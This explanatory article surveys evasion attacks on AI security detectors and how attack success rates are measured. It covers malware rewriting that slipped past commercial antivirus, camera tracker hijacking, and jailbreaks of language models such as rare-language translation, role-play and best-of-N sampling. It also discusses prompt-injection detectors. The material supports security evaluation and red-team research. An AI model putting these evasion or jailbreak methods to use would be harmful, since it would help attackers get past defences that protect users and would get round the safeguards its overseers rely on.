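# What attack success rates show about the security of deployed AI detectors and sensors

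## What are AI security systems, and how are they attacked?

An AI security system is a product or sensor that uses a learned model to detect, identify or block a threat. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect many inputs labelled with the right answer, such as files that analysts know are malicious or harmless, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The detector is the learned model that labels new inputs as harmful or harmless. The rest of the product consists of the sensor or software that collects the input, hand-written rules, and some means of acting on the detector's answer.

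Research on deceiving such models is older than the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work from 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to deceive neural networks, the type of model behind modern image recognition, and the literature has grown quickly since.

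AI security systems fall into three types. The first is software that classifies files, web pages or messages; a typical example is the antivirus program on an office laptop. The second is sensors that monitor their surroundings, such as a camera over a warehouse gate whose model draws a box around each person or vehicle in view. The third is biometric and screening devices that check who people are or what they carry, such as the walk-through weapons scanner at a school entrance.

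### From input to action

Suppose an email attachment, a Windows program, arrives on the laptop. The antivirus software captures it by reading its bytes before the user can open it. A model works on numbers, so the software next computes features, a list of measurements of the file in a fixed order. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides one such feature format, along with data on 3.2 million files. The format turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers, all computed without running the program. They record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 telltale pieces of text appear in it, and what its digital signature looks like. Of these numbers, 88 track errors and warnings from a tool that parses the file.

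The detector turns the list into one number, the score, which rises with the file's resemblance to the malicious files in the training data. It then compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, writes the features of a file m as ψ(m) = x and its score as P(m). The detector flags the file as malware when P(m) is at least the threshold, τ. The security system then acts on the verdict. For example, Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, holds a suspicious file back from running and sends it to a cloud service. Microsoft says that deep-learning models there classify the file's full content within seconds, and that the reply allows or blocks the file.

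A camera-based detector follows the same steps. The input is an image, the network computes its own features from the pixels, and the score measures how strongly a patch of the image matches the category "person". The action may be to sound an alarm in a guard's office or, in a car, to apply the brakes.

### Misses and false alarms

The scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. For example, suppose four malicious files score 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.55, and four harmless ones score 0.70, 0.58, 0.20 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.6 misses one malicious file and raises one false alarm (a harmless input labeled as harmful). A threshold of 0.5 catches every malicious file but raises two false alarms. A threshold of 0.9 raises no false alarms but misses two malicious files. Only a model whose scores overlap less can reduce both kinds of error at once.

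Joyce and colleagues measured one point on this curve. They trained a standard model on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the 12 weeks that followed. At the threshold where 1% of harmless files raised an alarm, the model caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. The remaining 5.52% is its baseline miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that it misses before anyone alters them. The test probably overstates the model's detection rate a little, because the dataset leaves out files whose status stayed unclear.

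Most files in ordinary use are harmless, so even a 1% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a million files would produce about 945 detections, 55 misses and 9,990 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. This is why many detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%, as Joyce and colleagues note. Any given model will detect fewer malicious files at that stricter threshold.

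Vendors let customers adjust how strict a detector is. Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* lists the settings an administrator can choose in Defender. The "high" level is more likely than the default to raise false alarms, and the "zero tolerance" level blocks every unknown program, including harmless ones.

The same trade-off applies to hardware. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Evolv, a company whose walk-through scanners stood in more than 800 schools. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then stabbed a student with it. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, as Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports from the court filing. These allegations led to a proposed settlement, not a court finding. The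 complaint doesn't describe anyone disguising the knife, so on the agency's account this was a baseline miss rather than an attack on the model.

### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack someone changes an input so that a trained detector misjudges it while the input keeps its harmful function. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, illustrate the basic technique with a harmless photograph of a school bus. An image model labels the bus correctly with 94% confidence. After a slight change to the pixels the same model labels it an ostrich, with 97% confidence. The attacker finds the change by solving an optimisation problem:

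maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's internal numbers, and δ is the change to the image. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from y, and ε limits the size of δ so that a person would hardly notice the change.

How the attacker solves this depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests mainly as a check against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the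 boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, also matter in security. For example, an attacker may know what kind of features a malware detector uses without knowing its parameters.

An attacker who can make few or no queries to the target may still succeed by transfer. They build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. However, the substitute has to approximate the target well, and Demetrio and colleagues point out that such a substitute is neither always available nor easy to build.

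A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change, and what limits the attacker's resources and number of attempts. These limits differ greatly between the three families. An attacker who owns a copy of an antivirus product can try a thousand variants of a file at home with almost no consequences for failure, while a person carrying a knife towards a weapons scanner has perhaps one attempt. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Vassilev and colleagues want every new defence tested against such attackers, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

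In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data, so the damage happens before the detector goes into use. An evasion attack changes the input instead and leaves the model as it is.

### Model inputs and real objects

The attack on the school bus is easy in one respect, because an image's pixels are both the model's input and what the attacker edits. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that an attacker can set any pixel to any valid colour and still have a picture. Programs are easier to break. If an attacker swaps one system call for another, the program may read a file where it should write one, and if they change an arbitrary byte in an instruction, it may crash. Spam has a milder form of the same problem, since the edited message must still get its pitch across to the reader.

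*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this gap. It distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model works on, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Software maps an object to its numbers, but nobody can reverse that mapping for programs, because a given list of 2,568 numbers may fit many programs or none. The mapping is also not differentiable, so a gradient over the numbers does not translate into edits to the program. The attacker has to edit the program and check the resulting numbers, and every edit has side effects. For example, adding content to shift the byte counts also changes the file's size.

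An attack on real objects therefore has to satisfy four constraints, according to Pierazzi and colleagues:

- The attacker can use only the edits that are available, which may mean adding code but never removing it.
- The object must keep its function. No general procedure can prove this for programs, so researchers check it with tests.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
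- The change must survive ordinary processing that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. One earlier attack only added entries to the manifest of an Android app, the file that declares its permissions and components, and a filter for unused permissions could strip such entries out again.

Unlike image attackers, malware authors need not keep their changes small, as *MAB-Malware* (2020) argues, because a user is unlikely to notice differences in a program that behaves as before. The Windows file format also contains regions that the operating system ignores when it loads a program. So the gap makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered malicious apps that evaded a well-known research detector and a hardened version of it,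 taking a few minutes per app on average.

The gap matters more for interpreting published results. Pierazzi and colleagues count roughly 40 papers on malware among the more than 1,600 on attacks of this type from the six years before their own. Many of those 40 altered only the numbers that represent a file, not the file itself. A success rate from such a paper is evidence that the model is brittle, but it does not show that a working malicious file with those features exists.

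When an attack uses a physical object, such as a sticker on a road sign or a printed pair of spectacle frames, the attacker does not control the distance, angle or light in which the camera records it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which altered images deceived an object detector across most of a digital sequence but failed across most of the same sequence in the physical world. Attackers respond by optimising one pattern over many simulated views, so that it works tolerably well in most of them. This takes effort and usually makes the pattern somewhat less effective.

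### The model and the system around it

Commercial products rarely depend on a single model. Joyce and colleagues built their dataset with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus products. Those products combine learned models with signatures, which match known malicious files, and heuristics, rules of thumb about suspicious traits. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes around 30 models that run in parallel in the cloud; the service combines their outputs with reputation rules and allow-lists to reach a decision. A product may therefore block an altered file because a signature caught it after the model failed, or let one through because of an allow-list entry. An outsider who sees only the verdict usually cannot tell which component was responsible.

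Adding layers of detection does not eliminate misses. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, after updates, at least five unrelated products flagged each file.

We therefore have to distinguish attacks that succeed at the component level, against the learned model alone, from those that succeed at the system level, in the outcome for the whole system in use. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) counts a model error as a system-level success only if an attacker can feasibly cause it under an explicit threat model and the resulting behaviour defeats something the system exists to do, such as reliable authentication.

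At the component level, an attack on the camera at the warehouse gate succeeds when the detector misses a person in one frame. At the system level, it succeeds when an intruder gets in without anyone responding, and missing one frame out of thirty in a second does not bring that about. Jia and colleagues studied an intermediate stage in driverless cars, the tracker, which links the detections from successive frames into a path. With commonly recommended settings, at 30 frames per second, the tracker drops an object only after 60 consecutive frames without a detection, or two seconds. They calculate that an attack aimed only at the detector would therefore need to succeed in more than 98% of frames, compared with 72% in the most recent road test they cite. Even at 98%, if each frame were an independent trial, a given stretch of 60 frames would contain no detection only about 30% of the time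 (0.98 to the power of 60). This figure is only a guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and so are not independent.

The tracker protects less than this suggests. Under the same settings, it starts following a new object only after six consecutive detections, so an intruder who enters the view already disguised can evade it much more easily than one who tries to vanish halfway across the yard. Jia and colleagues also designed an attack on the tracker itself, which makes the detector report the object slightly out of place so that the tracker follows the false position. On 20 recorded driving clips, attacking two or three consecutive frames was enough on average. Attacking three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time.

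## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Researchers have no shared convention for counting either number, so they choose which samples count as attempts, how many queries the attacker may make, who judges success, and whether one success in several tries is enough. Any of these choices can change the rate a great deal for the same detector.

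Take a test with 100 malicious files. The detector flags 95 of them as they are and misses 5. An attacker then sends 200 altered versions of each of the 95 detected files to the detector, 19,000 queries in all, and gets 38 of the files past it. At least three figures follow from this one test:

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detected files that escape after alteration | 38 / 95 | 40% |
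| All files that the detector ends up missing | (5 + 38) / 100 | 43% |
| Files that escape, per query | 38 / 19,000 | 0.2% |

All three are correct. The 40% measures what the attack adds, because it counts only files that the detector caught before they were altered. The 43% is the share of malware that would get past a customer's detector if every malware author used the attack, since it includes the five files that needed no alteration. The 0.2% is the success rate per query, which means the attacker makes 500 queries for each file that escapes. Quoted alone, it would make the detector look almost unbreakable, even though four in ten of the files it caught can get past it.

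### Which samples count

*PhantomCall* divides by the number of files that the detector caught before alteration, and describes this as the most common measure for attacks on malware detectors. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of all files submitted to the detector, which would give 38% in the example if the attacker left the five missed files alone. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides by the number of altered files. That gives 40% if the attacker keeps one final version of each file, but the rate could be far lower if all 19,000 versions count.

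The count of successes depends on what the attacker wants. The detector in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) sorts programs into malware and several harmless categories. The study counts the malware that the detector puts in any harmless category and, separately, the malware it puts in one harmless category chosen in advance. The second count can't be larger than the first. Similarly, someone attacking a face recognition system may want only to avoid being recognized, or may want to pass as a particular employee.

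Counting only detected files makes detectors hard to compare, because each detector catches a different set. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, compared nine versions of a malware detector designed for monthly retraining on recent files. They set each version's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on a shared set of harmless files, but the versions still caught different malware. A version that catches only blatant malware is attacked only on blatant malware, and may look robust for that reason. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the files that all nine versions detected, so every rate had the same denominator. This left a small sample of rather easily detected files. In one month, only 54 files qualified at the strictest threshold.

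Even with a shared denominator, the attack success rate leaves out files that the detector misses without an attack. Suppose one detector catches 95 of 100 files and loses 38 of them to an attack, while another catches 50 and loses 10. The second detector's attack success rate is 20%, half the first's 40%, but it misses 60 files in total, compared with 43 for the first. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their most resource-intensive defence cut the average success rate of one attack from 13% to about 3%, but the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught fell by 32–44%. A simpler version of the same defence was the better choice even though the attack's success rate was higher, at 5%, because the defence reduced detection by at most 4%.

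The attack success rate also leaves out false alarms. A detector that flags every file has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, calls the attack success rate the "overlook rate" and pairs it with an "overkill rate", the share of harmless runs in which the defence blocked a legitimate action.

### Who judges success

It is easy to tell whether an altered file evades a malware detector, because the detector either flags it or doesn't. Whether the file still works has to be checked separately. *PhantomCall* reports this as the share of successful evasions that behave as the original file did. If 40% of the files evade detection and 90% of those still work, the attack has produced working malware from 36% of the files. *PhantomCall* also reports the number of successful evasions per hour, because an attack that needs hours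 for each file poses a different threat from one that needs minutes.

Some studies define success more strictly. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) counts an attack as an overall success only if the file gets past the malware detector and also stays off a list that a second program compiles for human analysts. The second program looks for files that do not resemble the training data. The more files the analysts have time to inspect, the harder it is to stay off the list.

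An attack success rate also depends on when it is measured, and a rate from the day of the attack overstates the attacker's lasting success. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) tested altered malware against commercial products, with 90 runs per product. At first, 79 of the 90 runs (87.8%) got past Microsoft's Defender. The researchers left the successful files on connected computers and retested them a month later, when 69 of the 90 (76.7%) still got past it.

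An attack can also get past a detector and still do no damage. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack a language model. Only about two in five of the study's injections worked, even with no detector in place. Of the injections that two production detectors missed, 39–44% worked, compared with 37–46% of those they caught, so the detectors were no better at catching injections that worked than ones that didn't. Counting every miss as a hijacking would overstate the number of hijackings by a factor of more than two.

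When success depends on what a text means, the choice of judge can almost entirely determine the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The crudest judge counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave the attack 144 successes out of 150. Another judge, a language model, rated whether each answer was specific and convincing, and it counted 4 successes. The researchers read one model's 50 answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The study covers 50 requests and three small models, and nobody has validated the stricter judge in this setting, so it is better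 evidence about how judges differ than about how well the attack works.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. With a 2% chance per attempt, fifty attempts all fail with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. A detector that looks strong against one attempt may be weak against someone who can keep trying.

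However, this calculation assumes that every target has the same 2% chance of being defeated on each attempt. Suppose instead that attacks always succeed against 2% of targets and never succeed against the rest. The average success rate in one round is still 2%, but every later round defeats the same targets, so the share of targets defeated stays at 2% however long the attacker persists. Testers who make only one attempt per target cannot distinguish these two cases.

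Real cases usually lie somewhere in between, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for them. It treats each target's chance as a draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and whose average is α / (α + β). The share of targets that withstand all N attempts is then

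1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here ASR@N is the attack success rate when one success in N attempts is enough, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Applied to targets that all have the same 2% average, the two formulas give very different results:

| How the chance varies between targets | After 1 attempt | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
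| Every target has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| Chances vary moderately (α = 1, β = 49) | 2% | 51% |
| Most targets are nearly immune (α = 0.1, β = 4.9) | 2% | 22% |
| 2% always fall, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

For about six in ten targets in the third row, a single attempt has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A few weak targets account for most of the average success rate.

Finding out which row applies requires repeating the attacks. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran each of 384 attacks 50 times on a simulated language-model application. Many almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often, so the average over all 384 describes neither group well.

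A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. A malware detector normally gives the same file the same score every time, so sending that file fifty times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes the general point that when an attack keeps the best of N tries, the tries differ only if the attack or the target varies at random. A malware author gets a new try by altering the file again, usually based on the detector's last result, so these tries are different but not independent. Cameras are an intermediate case because successive frames differ, but only slightly.

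### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a reported rate as an estimate, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how the drug would work for patients in general. The quantity being estimated, which statisticians call the estimand, is the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model. For this purpose, the threat model has to include an exact criterion of success and the range of goals that attackers pursue.

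On this view, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures its estimand, with suitable inputs and an accurate judge. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not help meet either condition.

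Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The new method, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an older method that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But the older method had one try at each request, while the new method had 392 (eight answers under each of 49 settings) and was counted as successful if any of them worked. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

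Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many answers each was allowed. An attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64% when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request, compared with 32% for a science-fiction role-play that was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five answers, the role-play's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

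Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. For the larger of two models, the share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 0.2 under all but the most extreme settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

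The reason is that the chance of success is spread unevenly across requests, as in the table above. When the model has little randomness, a request tends to succeed every time or fail every time. With more randomness, many of the high chances fell and many of the zeros rose slightly. The average hardly changed, but more requests had some chance of success, and a small chance on each try can become a large one over 49 tries. The smaller model fit this pattern less well, because its single-answer success rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

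They also tried 160 requests from an earlier study without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each request at high temperature, and for 83% of the requests the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored under 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from trying many times.

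Part of that 83% may be judge error, because each extra answer gives the judge another chance to err. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each, they got a success rate of 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the judge, and some incoherent answers were counted as successes. After reading the answers informally themselves, they estimated the rate at about 42%.

Judge errors can spoil a comparison even when the number of tries is equal. Let α now be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected rate for single attempts is

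E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and mislabels 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those shares are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The systems are equally secure, but their measured rates differ by 14 points, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

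Chouldechova and colleagues use language models as their running example. Their temperature experiment does not carry over to detectors, since a typical malware detector has no such setting, but their warnings about denominators, numbers of tries and judge errors do. For example, malware researchers often judge whether an altered file still works by running it in a sandbox, a sealed test computer, which may recognise some kinds of altered malware better than others. The quality of the inputs also matters in both fields. Of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one published test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break the model provider's rules if the model complied. A malware collection full of mislabelled files would have the same defect.

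Another of their distinctions matters a great deal for physical attacks. Some studies let the attacker use a different trick on each target and count a target as beaten if any trick works. Others report the single best trick across all targets. Imagine three printed patterns, each of which deceives a different 30 out of 90 cameras. The rate is 100% by the first method and 33% by the second. An intruder who can wear only one pattern, and doesn't know which camera is over the gate, faces the second figure. (Biometric testing has its own convention, which is to report the most successful type of fake instead of an average.)

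Li and colleagues' results show how much an attack's success rate can depend on the detector. Their black-box attack, which edits real malware, succeeded 13% of the time on average against the undefended detector. On their own test files, the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older detector. A white-box attack that changed only the undefended detector's input numbers succeeded 100% of the time. The 13% applies to one attack on one detector, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the strength of either.

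### What zero successes prove

If 100 independent trials of an attack all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^100, which drops below 5% only when p is more than about 3%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out 2%. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound, which is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

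Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what clean results like this are worth. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The examples are again language models, but the calculations apply to any series of independent trials. The table gives some of Kaur's figures for the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every trial:

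| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The column for 520 trials matches the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. A clean result, meaning no failures, is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but a system that fails once in a thousand times would pass more often than not. Kaur accepts the criticisms that Chouldechova and colleagues make, but rejects the conclusion that such tests are close to worthless. In a comparison of a 1% failure rate with a 0.5% rate, 458 clean trials cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten. In a comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, 520 clean trials only multiply those odds by 0.77. A single failure in the 520 trials would multiply them by 1.54,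 so it would be stronger evidence than a clean result.

All of this depends on counting trials correctly. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each probe is guided by the last answer, because the probes are not independent. By that rule, the malware example at the start of this section has 95 trials, not 19,000. If none of the 95 files had escaped, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would have been about 3.1%. Counting each query as a trial would have given an upper bound of 0.016%.

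Similar samples create a milder version of the problem. If tests come in groups of m similar items, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 files, 25 from each of four malware families, a correlation of 0.1 makes that divisor 3.4, so the files would carry about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

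Sometimes more data does not help, or nobody could collect enough of it, as with very rare failures. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, then for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures would not halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. In such cases, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

In a second situation, the test inputs differ from what the system will receive in use. A detector that stops a million altered Windows programs may still miss every malicious document. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries represent only ordinary use. Real attacks might look more like the test sets, but Kaur knows of no large public collection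 of them that could be used to check this.

More data also doesn't help when an attack works equally well on secure and insecure systems, because a failure is then no evidence of which kind of system was attacked. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones, a single failure lowers the odds that the system is insecure ninefold. If it succeeds against 90% of insecure systems and 85% of secure ones, even five failures in a row lower the odds by less than that. The attack success rate against insecure systems is 90% in both cases, so it cannot explain why the evidence is stronger in one than in the other.

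The practical remedy is to try the same attack on a system already known to be vulnerable, as a positive control. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they checked that their attack still beat MalConv more than 90% of the time. That makes it less likely that their 13% reflects a badly executed attack. Kaur's method also needs the rate against acceptably secure systems, which Kaur concedes is harder to estimate.

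## How often do altered malicious programs get past commercial detectors?

Altered malicious programs get past isolated research models in most attempts. They usually get past commercial antivirus products less often, though the rate varies widely between products and tests. One direct test of four products altered malicious files that each product's scanner had caught, and 24% to 42% of them then escaped that scanner, depending on the product. Most products also watch what a program does once it starts, and this second check stops many files the scanner misses.

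### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight reported an evasion attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that relies on machine learning. The Russian antivirus vendor Kaspersky cites their work as a real case of a white-box attack. Such an attack is possible when a product runs its detector on the customer's computer, because anyone with a copy can take the software apart and recover the model.

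Kaspersky describes two other arrangements that reveal less to an attacker. In the more common one, software on the customer's computer extracts a file's features and sends them to a model on the vendor's servers. An attacker can work out what the features are and get a verdict on any file by scanning it, but doesn't have the model. In the other, the vendor collects the whole file and does everything on its own servers. Kaspersky considers this the hardest to attack, but legal restrictions and the volume of traffic stop vendors from collecting every file.

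Academic research has mostly assumed that attackers have generous access to the detector. *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Examples for Interpreting Malware Classifiers* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts 14 papers on attacks against Windows malware detectors, of which nine assumed white-box access and five used black-box attacks. Some black-box research also lets the attacker see the model's confidence score, which commercial products do not reveal. Song and colleagues call white-box attacks on commercial products unrealistic because attackers cannot obtain inside knowledge. The Cylance case is a counterexample, at least for products that ship their model to the customer.

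### Near-perfect rates on research models

Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, attacked three neural networks that classify Windows programs from their raw bytes. The attack rewrites a program's own instructions into equivalent ones, piece by piece, and keeps each change only if the gradient suggests it will push the score towards "harmless". Many earlier attacks added bytes that never run, and a defender can strip or blank out those bytes before classifying the file. Rewritten instructions are much harder to clean up.

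The test used 100 malicious files that the researchers' own models had detected with high confidence, at a threshold that gave a 0.1% false alarm rate. Because the outcome depended partly on chance, Lucas and colleagues ran each attack ten times per file, with up to 200 rounds per run. The strongest version of the attack got every file past MalConv, the older detector from the previous section, in at least one of the ten runs, and 97% of individual runs succeeded. For a second network, the figures were 100% and 95%.

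Making these two detectors stricter barely helped. Lucas and colleagues repeated the attack with a threshold low enough to flag about a third of harmless programs, and individual runs still succeeded 92% of the time against MalConv and 90% against the second network. Rewriting the files at random, without guidance from the model, got at most four of the 100 files past any of the three networks.

A black-box version of the attack, which used only the model's score, got 95% of files past MalConv, 92% past the second network and 59% past the third in at least one of three runs. The attack was limited to 200 rounds, but a single round could involve hundreds of queries, because the attack queried the model after every attempted change and could change each of hundreds of functions in a program. An attacker would also need a product that returned scores.

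### The 85% figure for a commercial product

Lucas and colleagues then tested altered files on commercial products. Contract terms prevented them from using the original dataset, so they took 95 malicious programs from another source, altered them to get past the research models, and submitted them to the 68 antivirus products on VirusTotal. This was a test of transfer, because the attack chose its changes without using the commercial products' detection results.

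Before alteration, a median of 55 of the 68 products detected each file. The median fell to 43 after random rewriting and to between 33 and 36 after the guided attack, depending on the version of the attack and the model it targeted. Random rewriting, which targets no model, was therefore enough to cause more than half of the fall. Lucas and colleagues suggest that it broke fragile mechanisms such as signatures. They attribute the further fall to some products' reliance on machine learning or on other checks made before a program runs. Among the 15 products whose vendors advertised machine learning, the median fell from 12 detections to between seven and nine.

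One popular product, which Lucas and colleagues do not name, labelled 85% of the altered files from one version of the attack as harmless. This often-quoted figure is the attacker's best case, the highest result among 68 products and several versions of the attack. In the median case, about half of the products still detected the file. The researchers submitted only altered files that had already evaded a research model, so the sample excluded the attack's failures. Some of the 85% may also be files that the product would have missed before alteration, because the figure is a share of all the altered files rather than of those whose originals it had detected. A VirusTotal verdict also does not show whether the product would have stopped the program once it ran on a customer's computer.

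However, an attacker who tested each change against the product itself, instead of relying on transfer, might exceed 85%.

Averages across many products have a different weakness. They don't show how any leading product performed, or whether a learned model or some older component was at fault. According to Kaspersky, Demetrio and his co-authors reported only an average across the products on VirusTotal for their payload-injection attack, which they developed on public models. The attack copies content from harmless programs into malicious ones and leaves the original code unchanged. It is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful variants, looks for additions that lower the score, with a penalty for adding too many bytes.

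### Four products tested directly

Song and colleagues attacked four leading commercial antivirus products directly, installing the free version of each on its own virtual machine. They started with 1,000 malicious files that more than 80% of the products on VirusTotal flagged. The attack combined random changes to a file's structure, contents and code, and favoured the types of change that had worked before. Its only feedback was whether the product deleted or disinfected the file within a fixed time. The researchers then ran the files that escaped detection in a sandbox, where between 91% and 98% of them, depending on the product, still showed at least 80% of their original malicious behaviours.

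For comparison, the study also tested attacks on two open-source detectors: ClamAV, which relies on signatures, and EMBER, a machine-learning detector. The attack success rate in the table counts only working files that the detector had caught before they were altered. The last column also includes files that the detector missed from the start.

| Detector | Detected before alteration | Attack success rate | Missed in total after the attack |
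|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 95.2% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| Product 2 | 100% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Product 3 | 99.6% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Product 4 | 93.6% | 24.3% | 29.1% |
| ClamAV | 78.4% | 17.2% | 35.1% |
| EMBER | 83.0% | 56.0% | 63.7% |

ClamAV has the lowest attack success rate but misses more files in total than three of the four commercial products. Song and colleagues also warn against calling it the most robust, because its signatures are public and an attacker could design changes to break them.

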